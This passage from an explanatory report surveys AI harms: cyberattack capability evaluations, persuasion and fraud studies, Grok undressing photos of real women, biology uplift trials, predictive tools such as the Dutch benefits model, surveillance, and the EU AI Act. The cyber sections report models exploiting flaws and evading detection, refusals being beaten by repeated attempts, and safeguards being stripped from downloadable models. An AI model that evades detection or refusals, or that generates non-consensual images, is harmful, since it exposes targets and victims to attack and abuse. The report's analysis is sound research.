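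Detection may still be a serious obstacle for attackers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but its attacks on fully hardened targets failed. The model was also hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, scoring 52 per cent to Sol's 51. A company with people watching its network might therefore have stopped some of the attacks that succeeded in AISI's test.

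Criminals and governments already use AI, though often not the best models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a British government agency, has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC says these attacks cost little largely because attackers can combine free hacking software with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It also says that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. AI has mainly made attackers faster, more thorough and cheaper to employ, which raises the number of attempts.

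One such attack hit the European Commission in October. It reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. The attackers reportedly used a free AI tool released in July. In November, the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the tool, and that some break-ins went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The attack was the first involving an AI tool that the EU had reported, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

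More AI-assisted attacks don't necessarily mean more attacks overall. In early November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* that AI was uncovering a surge of software flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. Some attackers may be using AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand, and an estimate of the harm AI adds should exclude the harm from those attacks.

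### Persuasion and fraud

AI can now persuade people better than professionals can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose the topic, researched it in advance and could earn a £1,000 bonus. Experts who had practised against the AI could match it only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, so its advantage seems to come mostly from supplying a lot of information quickly. In a final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give their own money to Save the Children.

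*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested something closer to fraud than charitable giving is. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the worse fund reduced the share of good choices by almost 30 percentage points. People paid to promote a fund were significantly less effective. The chatbot had just as much influence when participants were told it came from a bank with an interest in their choice, so warning labels may offer little protection. The chatbot's advantage over the paid promoters counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not clearly beat trained people at such persuasion, although the funds were not real and the promoters may not have been trained.

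The same chatbot increased good choices by more than 20 points when it promoted the better fund, so persuasive AI also helps honest advisers, although it is usually the fraudster who makes first contact.

Political persuasion is harder, because most people don't want to discuss policy with a stranger. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it. Experiments that pay people to read mostly test acceptance. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two such experiments, with 19,145 participants in total, in which seven frontier models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

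Persuaders could try to get around people's reluctance by hiding the persuasion in a chatbot people already use for other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with arguments about a universal basic income. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a tiny fraction of the usual difference between people's opinions. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them about ten times as far, but the researchers measured that effect immediately afterward, and it may have partly faded later.

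These findings are more reassuring about elections than about fraud, because a political campaign has to move a large number of voters, while a fraudster can make a living from one reply in a thousand. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, a third more than for 2023, but that total doesn't show how much was due to AI, and it includes many crimes that needed no AI.

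### Sexual images made without consent

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot built into it, would edit photographs of real women to undress them. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of the images showed children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. The European Commission and Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened investigations. X first restricted the feature to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

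This did not require frontier capability. Other software had been able to make such images for years, but people had to find it and then publish the results themselves. Grok was available on the same site as the victims' photographs and acquaintances, so people made far more attempts and each image could do more damage.

Fixing the problem didn't require frontier capability either, since the company could change what Grok was allowed to do. Better image recognition can help platforms find copies, and since May 2026 an American law has required them to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. But classmates or colleagues can see and save a picture in that time, and removing it from the platform doesn't undo that.

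### Biological weapons

A small change in an attacker's chance of success could matter most in biology. Amodei wrote in June that he believed biological risks "may soon follow" cyberattacks. This was a forecast by someone who runs a company that sells both AI and the safeguards around it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the most direct test, a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of practical tasks, some with language models and the others with only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance.

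A model can explain a procedure well to someone who still can't carry it out, because laboratory work depends on skills people learn by doing it. But the trial used models that are more than a year out of date. It also couldn't have detected a change from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, or shown how much a model would help someone who already had those skills.

Developers' own tests are less reassuring. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Failing to rule this out doesn't show that the models would help, but it was a good reason for the safeguards with so much at stake.

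### Why defenders are slower

Defenders can search for software flaws with the same models. Martin reports that the Linux project, whose software runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month, and that large technology companies now fix hundreds in one update. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) describes a similar search of connected devices. Defenders have an advantage here, because once everyone has repaired a flaw, no attacker can use it. If developers checked all new code this way before releasing it, attackers could eventually run short of flaws.

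But repairs only help once people install them. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to test and install an update, and attackers need 20 days to develop an attack on the flaw it repairs. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' 20 days to one, the hospital is exposed for 29, and it would have to install the update within 11 days to be as safe as before. Even if AI helps the software maker just as much as the attackers, the hospital is less safe if it still takes 30 days to install the update.

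Rushing to patch security flaws can itself cause disruption. A string of technology outages in November 2026 hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and the US National Security Agency, among others. The Associated Press reported no evidence that a cyberattack had caused them, but the US director of national intelligence attributed the security agency's outage to its rush to patch flaws. Geller (2026) reports in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* that a trade group for infrastructure operators saw the outages as a preview of a chaotic future.

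*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, that the difference between the two sides extends beyond patching. An attack either works or doesn't, which gives an AI agent a clear signal to learn from, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders often can't tell whether a measure has worked. They also have to change live systems, where a mistake can shut down the business they are protecting. Chismon writes that some company boards would see little difference between that and a successful attack. An attacker's agents can therefore work through the night, while a defender needs a person to approve each risky step.

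Whether more capable AI helps attackers more than defenders depends partly on how defenders choose to deploy it. Chismon suggests starting with uses where an error does little damage, such as summarising reports of new threats. For more ambitious uses, he suggests asking how far a mistake would spread and whether staff could reverse it. The NCSC is building a system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks, but Chismon considers fully automatic defence an unsolved problem and advises organisations not to wait for it.

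### Safeguards, tiered access and downloadable models

Developers train models to refuse attackers' requests for dangerous help. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around these refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined user can still try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, a user who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also looks for suspicious patterns across conversations and makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky.

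Refusals also hinder defenders, who often need to ask the same questions as attackers. A developer can reduce this problem with tiered access, giving trusted users abilities that it withholds from the public. Anthropic did so in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

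Tiered access gives defenders a head start, in line with Bostrom's advice about the order of inventions. But a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may not qualify, or may not know to apply. Tiered access also depends on keeping attackers from getting accounts, and the illegal resellers that the NCSC mentions show how hard that is.

The head start may be short. Anyone can run a downloadable model without its developer's monitoring and can remove its safeguards. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests GLM-5.2, a downloadable model released in June 2026, matched the hacking skills Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. The gap in these tests was six to ten months in 2025 and has narrowed to four or five. If it stayed that short, anyone could download something like GPT-6.2 Astra by about April 2027. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether downloadable models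 will repeat the most recent jumps in ability, so the gap could widen again.

Even a short head start helps defenders if they use it to repair the flaws that the stronger model finds. It helps much less against fraud and fake images, because the models criminals need for those are already free.

### The balance in each area

In February, Bengio and colleagues thought it uncertain whether AI would help cyber attackers or defenders more. Evidence since then suggests that it helps attackers more for now, especially against organisations that are slow to install updates. Large companies with good security staff may have an advantage over attackers, because they can search their own systems for flaws with the best models before criminals get access to those models. The long-run balance is unknown. It depends on whether flaws are found and fixed faster than new code creates them, and on whether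 models get better at avoiding detection, a skill on which GPT-6 Astra had made almost no progress.

More capable AI probably helps fraudsters more than their victims. A bank can use AI to spot suspicious payments, but the person who answers a scam message usually has no security team and may trust a fluent, well-informed stranger. Bengio and colleagues found that these harms were well documented but that systematic data on how common they are was limited, which is still the main gap in the evidence. In politics, neither attackers nor defenders have a clear advantage, because rival campaigns can use the same models and voters can ignore all of their messages.

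For sexual images, AI clearly helps abusers more than defenders. More capable models would change this little, because abusers' tools already work and the harm occurs before a defender can act. Rules about what companies may build into their products seem more useful than better models.

In biology, there is too little evidence to say whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. AI could speed up vaccine design, and Amodei argues that faster drug approval would help with biodefence. But people would still have to make a vaccine and deliver it while an outbreak spread. The laboratory trial found no clear uplift from 2025 models, and repeating it with today's models would be the quickest way to check whether that is still true.

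## Harmful purposes, where a working tool is the problem

Unlike fraudsters and hackers, a welfare office, an insurer or an army may obey the law and still harm people with AI because of the job it gives the tool. Making the tool work better can then increase the harm.

| | The tool doesn't work | The tool works |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable purpose | People miss out, as with the first version of Epic's sepsis model | People benefit, as with the chatbot that speaks for deaf couriers |
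| Harmful purpose | Some of the intended victims escape, but other people suffer by mistake | The harm happens as planned, as when an insurer delays treatment to save money |

Making a tool more capable helps nearly everyone when its purpose is good, but when its purpose is harmful, it helps some people and hurts others. Suppose a government uses face recognition to arrest people who attended a peaceful protest. A poor system identifies 40 of the 100 protesters, along with 200 people who were at home that day. A better system identifies 95 protesters and only 5 people who were at home. Arrests fall from 240 to 100, and residents who never protest are much safer. But the protest movement, which could have survived the poor system, loses almost everyone.

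### Tools for tasks they cannot do

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that both sellers and critics of AI tend to assume that it works. Critics then debate whether a product is fair or its users can be trusted, when they should first ask whether it does anything useful. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against the harm it does. The paper classifies 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself failed.

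Some of these products attempted the impossible. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer from a person's face whether they were a criminal. More data couldn't have made it work, because there is no plausible link between a person's face and criminality. Raji and colleagues think much predictive policing is also impossible, for the more practical reason that nobody has an accurate record of all crimes to train a model on. Police records depend on where officers patrol and which victims come forward.

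Other products do something, but not what the buyer needs. Amazon promoted its face-recognition software to police with the confidence threshold set at 80 or 85 per cent. The American Civil Liberties Union tested the software on members of Congress at its default setting, and it matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use 95 or 99 per cent, but at least one police customer said it hadn't known it needed to change the setting.

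A tool that fails can do serious damage even when its purpose is acceptable. In 2015 the company that ran English tests for British visas used voice recognition to look for candidates who had sent someone else to take the test. The company classified 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas without the expertise to check the results. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 per cent. If those rates are the share of accusations that were wrong, the company falsely accused between about 340 and 10,000 people.

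In 2022, Raji and colleagues thought that people worried about the misuse of language models were overlooking how badly the models worked. That was a fair point then, but the models now persuade people better than professionals do. As more tools work, fewer harmful projects will fail for technical reasons, so what people use the tools for matters more.

### The objections to predictive optimisation

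A college would be using predictive optimisation if it admitted the applicants whom a machine-learning model predicted would get the highest grades. Using a fixed test score, or a model that copied its admissions officers' past decisions, would not count. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) identifies 47 possible examples and examines eight with serious consequences. The eight include COMPAS, which American courts use to help decide whether to hold defendants before trial, and the health tool that gave sicker Black patients the same scores as healthier White ones.

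The paper makes seven objections. The last column of the table considers what would remain of each if every prediction came true.

| Objection | Example | With perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may lead to a bad decision | Setting higher bail for a risky defendant can make reoffending more likely | Remains |
| The model predicts the wrong thing | Courts care about crimes, but the data record arrests | Remains |
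| The training data don't match the people the tool is used on | In some places with a national pre-trial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data | Disappears |
| Individual lives are hard to predict | COMPAS has 137 inputs and does about as well as a formula with two | Disappears |
| Error rates differ between groups | COMPAS has a higher rate of false alarms for Black defendants | The errors disappear, but not the inequality behind them |
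| People can't properly challenge the decision | Defendants couldn't correct false criminal records that COMPAS used | There are fewer mistakes to challenge, but people still need reasons |
| People change their behaviour to suit the score | A proposed scoring system for kidney transplants would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed early | The bad incentive remains |

The first objection is the most important for judging more capable AI. Suppose a college's model correctly predicts that two students will drop out. One is failing the course and would stay if she had a tutor. The other is moving to a different city, so a tutor wouldn't keep him enrolled. To spend its money well, the college needs to know whom a tutor would help, and it can't learn that from even a perfect forecast of who will leave.

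Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. One hospital model predicted that patients with asthma had a lower risk of returning to hospital. Their risk was lower only because doctors had been sending them to intensive care. A hospital that withheld intensive care because of the prediction would have made it false and endangered the patients. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* describes the opposite problem in unemployment, where a prediction of high risk can cause the outcome it predicts. For example, an employment office might stop helping people whom its model rates as unlikely to find work.

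Developers could run experiments to learn which decisions help, but this takes time. A lender would have to wait years to see which borrowers repaid, and the results might not apply to another lender. The blog post *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) introduces a working paper that favours this approach over pursuing accuracy alone.

The objection about groups is partly arithmetic. Suppose a tool predicts which defendants will reoffend in two groups of 100, and that 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will do so. In each group, the tool flags 60 per cent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. In group A it flags 50 people, including 20 of the 50 who would not reoffend. In group B it flags 20 people, including 8 of the 80 who would not reoffend. Someone who would not reoffend therefore has a 40 per cent risk of being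 flagged in group A and a 10 per cent risk in group B, although the tool is equally accurate in both groups by the first two measures. A perfect tool would raise no false alarms, but it would still recommend jailing more people from group A. If poverty or past discrimination had caused the difference in reoffending, jail would do nothing about the cause.

### How far the objections reach

Wang and colleagues conclude that people should presume predictive optimisation illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise. They accept it where little depends on the result, as when a travel agency predicts who wants a holiday and sends those people advertisements. They demand more justification from governments than from companies, and more for tools that impose burdens, such as jail, than for tools that offer opportunities. They also demand more when people can't go elsewhere, which is true of someone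 facing a court but usually not of a job applicant.

Defenders of these tools reply that the alternatives are bad too. Judges are inconsistent and biased, and written rules are often crude. A welfare rule may treat a family just above the poverty line like a rich one, or favour veterans because they lobbied well. Wang and colleagues answer that a simple formula can often match a complicated model, and that colleges or research funders could draw lots among qualified applicants instead of trying to pick the best.

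Their evidence doesn't fully settle this. They checked seven objections against eight tools, but had only partial or circumstantial evidence for many of the 56 combinations. They also judge the tools mainly against their makers' promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A tool can fall short of all those promises and still do less harm than the officials it replaces. Only a comparison would show that, which is a good reason to require one from developers.

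### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a predictive model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check. Over the following years the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and sent some of them bills for tens of thousands of euros or more. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

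The model picked out benefit claims that looked likely to contain mistakes, and it treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. Officials then examined the claims and decided what to do. Investigators also pursued groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. If officials found a small mistake, such as a missing signature, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back. Wang and colleagues therefore give the software too much of the blame when they write on their website that the algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents.

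The number of people involved has grown since the resignation. About 69,500 parents had applied for compensation by the end of 2023, according to the Dutch finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025), though the government has not recognised all of them as victims. Officials had assessed every application by the end of 2025, according to a February 2026 letter to the Dutch parliament. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000, and had received an average of €40,400 after this assessment.

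Children suffered as well. Mathlouti (2026), in the parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Mathlouti*, said that about 120,000 were affected and that the number was still rising. Social services removed some of them from their homes, and the government was still reporting on its measures to help them in a September letter (reproduced in 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)*, 2026). The government wanted to finish paying compensation by the end of 2027 but now expects to miss that date. The responsible minister told parliament that each year of delay costs about €200 million (reported in Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, 2026).

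Several of the seven objections apply. The model looked for mistakes, which are weak evidence of intent to defraud, and parents had no effective way to contest the outcome. A more accurate model would have spared families whose forms were correct. But a perfect one would have found every family that had made a small mistake, and the authority would have sent each of them a ruinous bill. Because the rule was so harsh, better detection could have increased the number of victims.

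### An insurer's prediction of recovery times

UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, faces a lawsuit over a similar problem. It has used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Patients' families, who sued in 2023, allege that the company used these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of their claims but let others proceed, including breach of contract.

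The families say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, and that more than nine in ten of those appeals succeeded. UnitedHealth says the program only guides staff and doesn't make decisions about coverage. The court didn't decide who was right in its February ruling. Even if the families' figures are correct, they wouldn't show that nine in ten of all refusals were wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

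Greater accuracy might not help these patients. Such a program is trained on how long earlier patients stayed, and some of them presumably left because their insurer stopped paying. It could predict every departure correctly without showing when a patient was well enough to go home. If the families are right about the company's motive, a more convincing estimate would also be harder for a doctor to dispute.

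### Services that raise GDP and lower welfare

People can also choose a service freely and be worse off because it exists. In the 2024 paper that produced his 0.66 per cent forecast, Acemoglu estimated what this might mean for services that use AI to manipulate people. He started from an experiment with college students by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. On average, users were willing to pay $59 a month to keep TikTok and $47 to keep Instagram. But they would also have paid $28 to have everyone they knew leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. A student who quits alone loses touch with friends, so students may pay to stay on a platform they would prefer nobody used.

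Averaging the two platforms gives $53 of revenue that a company could collect from each user and $19 of net harm. Each dollar of revenue therefore comes with about 36 cents of harm. Acemoglu then estimated how much money such activities might bring in:

| Component | Share of American GDP |
|---|---|
| Revenue of Meta, Alphabet, Snapchat, TikTok and X ($460 billion) | 1.64% |
| Spending on computer security ($78 billion) | 0.28% |
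| Attackers' spending, assumed to be a third of that | 0.09% |
| Total | about 2% |

Multiplying 2 per cent by 0.36 gives a loss of 0.72 per cent. In an economy of about $28 trillion, GDP would rise by about $560 billion while people became worse off by the equivalent of $200 billion.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the website LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu gives no reason to expect AI to do the same kind of harm as social media, and that he leaves out good new tasks, which his own earlier work treats as a major source of growth. Both objections are sound. The students' feelings about TikTok are weak evidence about spending on computer security, which protects people. Two thirds of the $460 billion is Alphabet's worldwide revenue, which includes search advertising and cloud computing. Without Alphabet, the same method gives a loss of 0.33 per cent, though this also excludes YouTube.

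Acemoglu himself calls the figures "merely suggestive". The experiment supports his general point that a company's revenue can overstate its value to users, but the figures don't forecast what AI will do. The chatbot that steered people towards the worse of two funds is more direct evidence about AI. A bank could earn money from such a chatbot, and customers would lose more if the chatbot worked better.

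### Surveillance

A government that records everyone's messages still needs someone to read them. Reading 50 messages a day from each of a million people would take 25,000 officers, each reading 2,000 a day. The cost of those officers has protected people even where the law did not. A language model can read all 50 million messages, and a more capable one misses fewer hints, jokes and code words.

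The use of working AI tools for harmful purposes is part of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

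The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

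Both sides' positions hold even if Claude works well. The Pentagon can argue that elected governments should decide how to defend a country, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto a mission. Anthropic can argue that legislators wrote the surveillance laws when reading everyone's messages was impractical, so those laws may permit surveillance nobody would have voted for. Both arguments are reasonable. If Congress limited such surveillance, the public would depend less on a company's contract.

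### The Minab school strike

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled military system from Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

The role of AI in that strike is disputed. Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says no evidence shows its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he didn't know what role Claude had played in this one, if any. The public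 evidence therefore doesn't establish that an AI system chose the school or that Claude contributed to the strike.

The reported causes would be consistent with software that worked as its makers intended. If a database still lists a school as a military building, a better system will find that building faster. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, so even ten people sharing the final checks around the clock would each have had about 14 minutes per target. Planners may have prepared many of the targets long before, but at that speed a human decision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

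### What the EU bans

The European Union's AI Act bans some purposes outright. Article 5 prohibits the following:

- manipulating people with hidden or deceptive techniques in ways that are likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty to similar effect
- scoring people on their behaviour or character, then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did
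- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building face-recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data, such as faces, to infer race, politics, religion, union membership or sexual orientation
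- live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as looking for a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack
- generating realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent
- generating child sexual abuse material.

The last two bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Legislators added them by amendment after the scandal over Grok editing photographs to undress people. One negotiator told the European Parliament that the purpose of apps that do this was "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, overwhelmingly women.

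The Act regulates AI by use because the same ability can help or harm. Software that reads emotions from faces might help a therapist, or a manager might use it to identify employees who look unhappy. A law that limited how well software could read faces would stop both uses. But the Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most powerful, because nobody can predict everything people will do with them.

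Most of the tools that Wang and colleagues criticise remain legal in Europe. Systems that judge job applicants, public benefit claims or creditworthiness are high-risk under the Act, so their makers and users will have to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. But the July amendments postponed those requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Until then, a welfare office could introduce a model like the Dutch one without meeting them, though privacy and discrimination law would still apply.

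The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have covered Maven. Governments agreed at a United Nations conference in November to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but left open whether the rules would be binding.

### Tools with many uses

Bans can block good uses as well as bad ones. If a university predicts that a student will drop out, it can offer her a tutor, or it can persuade her to leave before she hurts its statistics. Banning the prediction would protect her from that pressure to leave, but it would also deprive her of the tutoring.

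Suppose nine organisations each do €1 million worth of good with a tool and a tenth does €20 million of harm. Banning the tool avoids a net loss of €11 million. Banning only the harmful use is better, because it keeps the €9 million of benefits. But if inspectors prevent only half the harm, the remaining €10 million outweighs those benefits, and banning the tool would have been slightly better. The case for banning only the harmful use therefore depends on whether anyone can see what the tool's owners do with it, which is easier with a company's hiring software than with a secret police database.

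Narrow bans can protect good uses, but they are easier to avoid. The ban on crime prediction covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality, so a tool that also considers a person's criminal record may fall outside it. The new ban on intimate images can instead depend on whether the provider has taken reasonable and adequate safety measures, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A general image generator can stay on the market if it has good filters, but not if it readily undresses people in photos.

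No list of forbidden purposes would have ruled out what the Dutch tax authority did, because almost everyone accepts preventing benefit fraud as a legitimate purpose. Families would have needed a rule that kept repayments in proportion to the mistake, and an official with the time and authority to hear their appeal.
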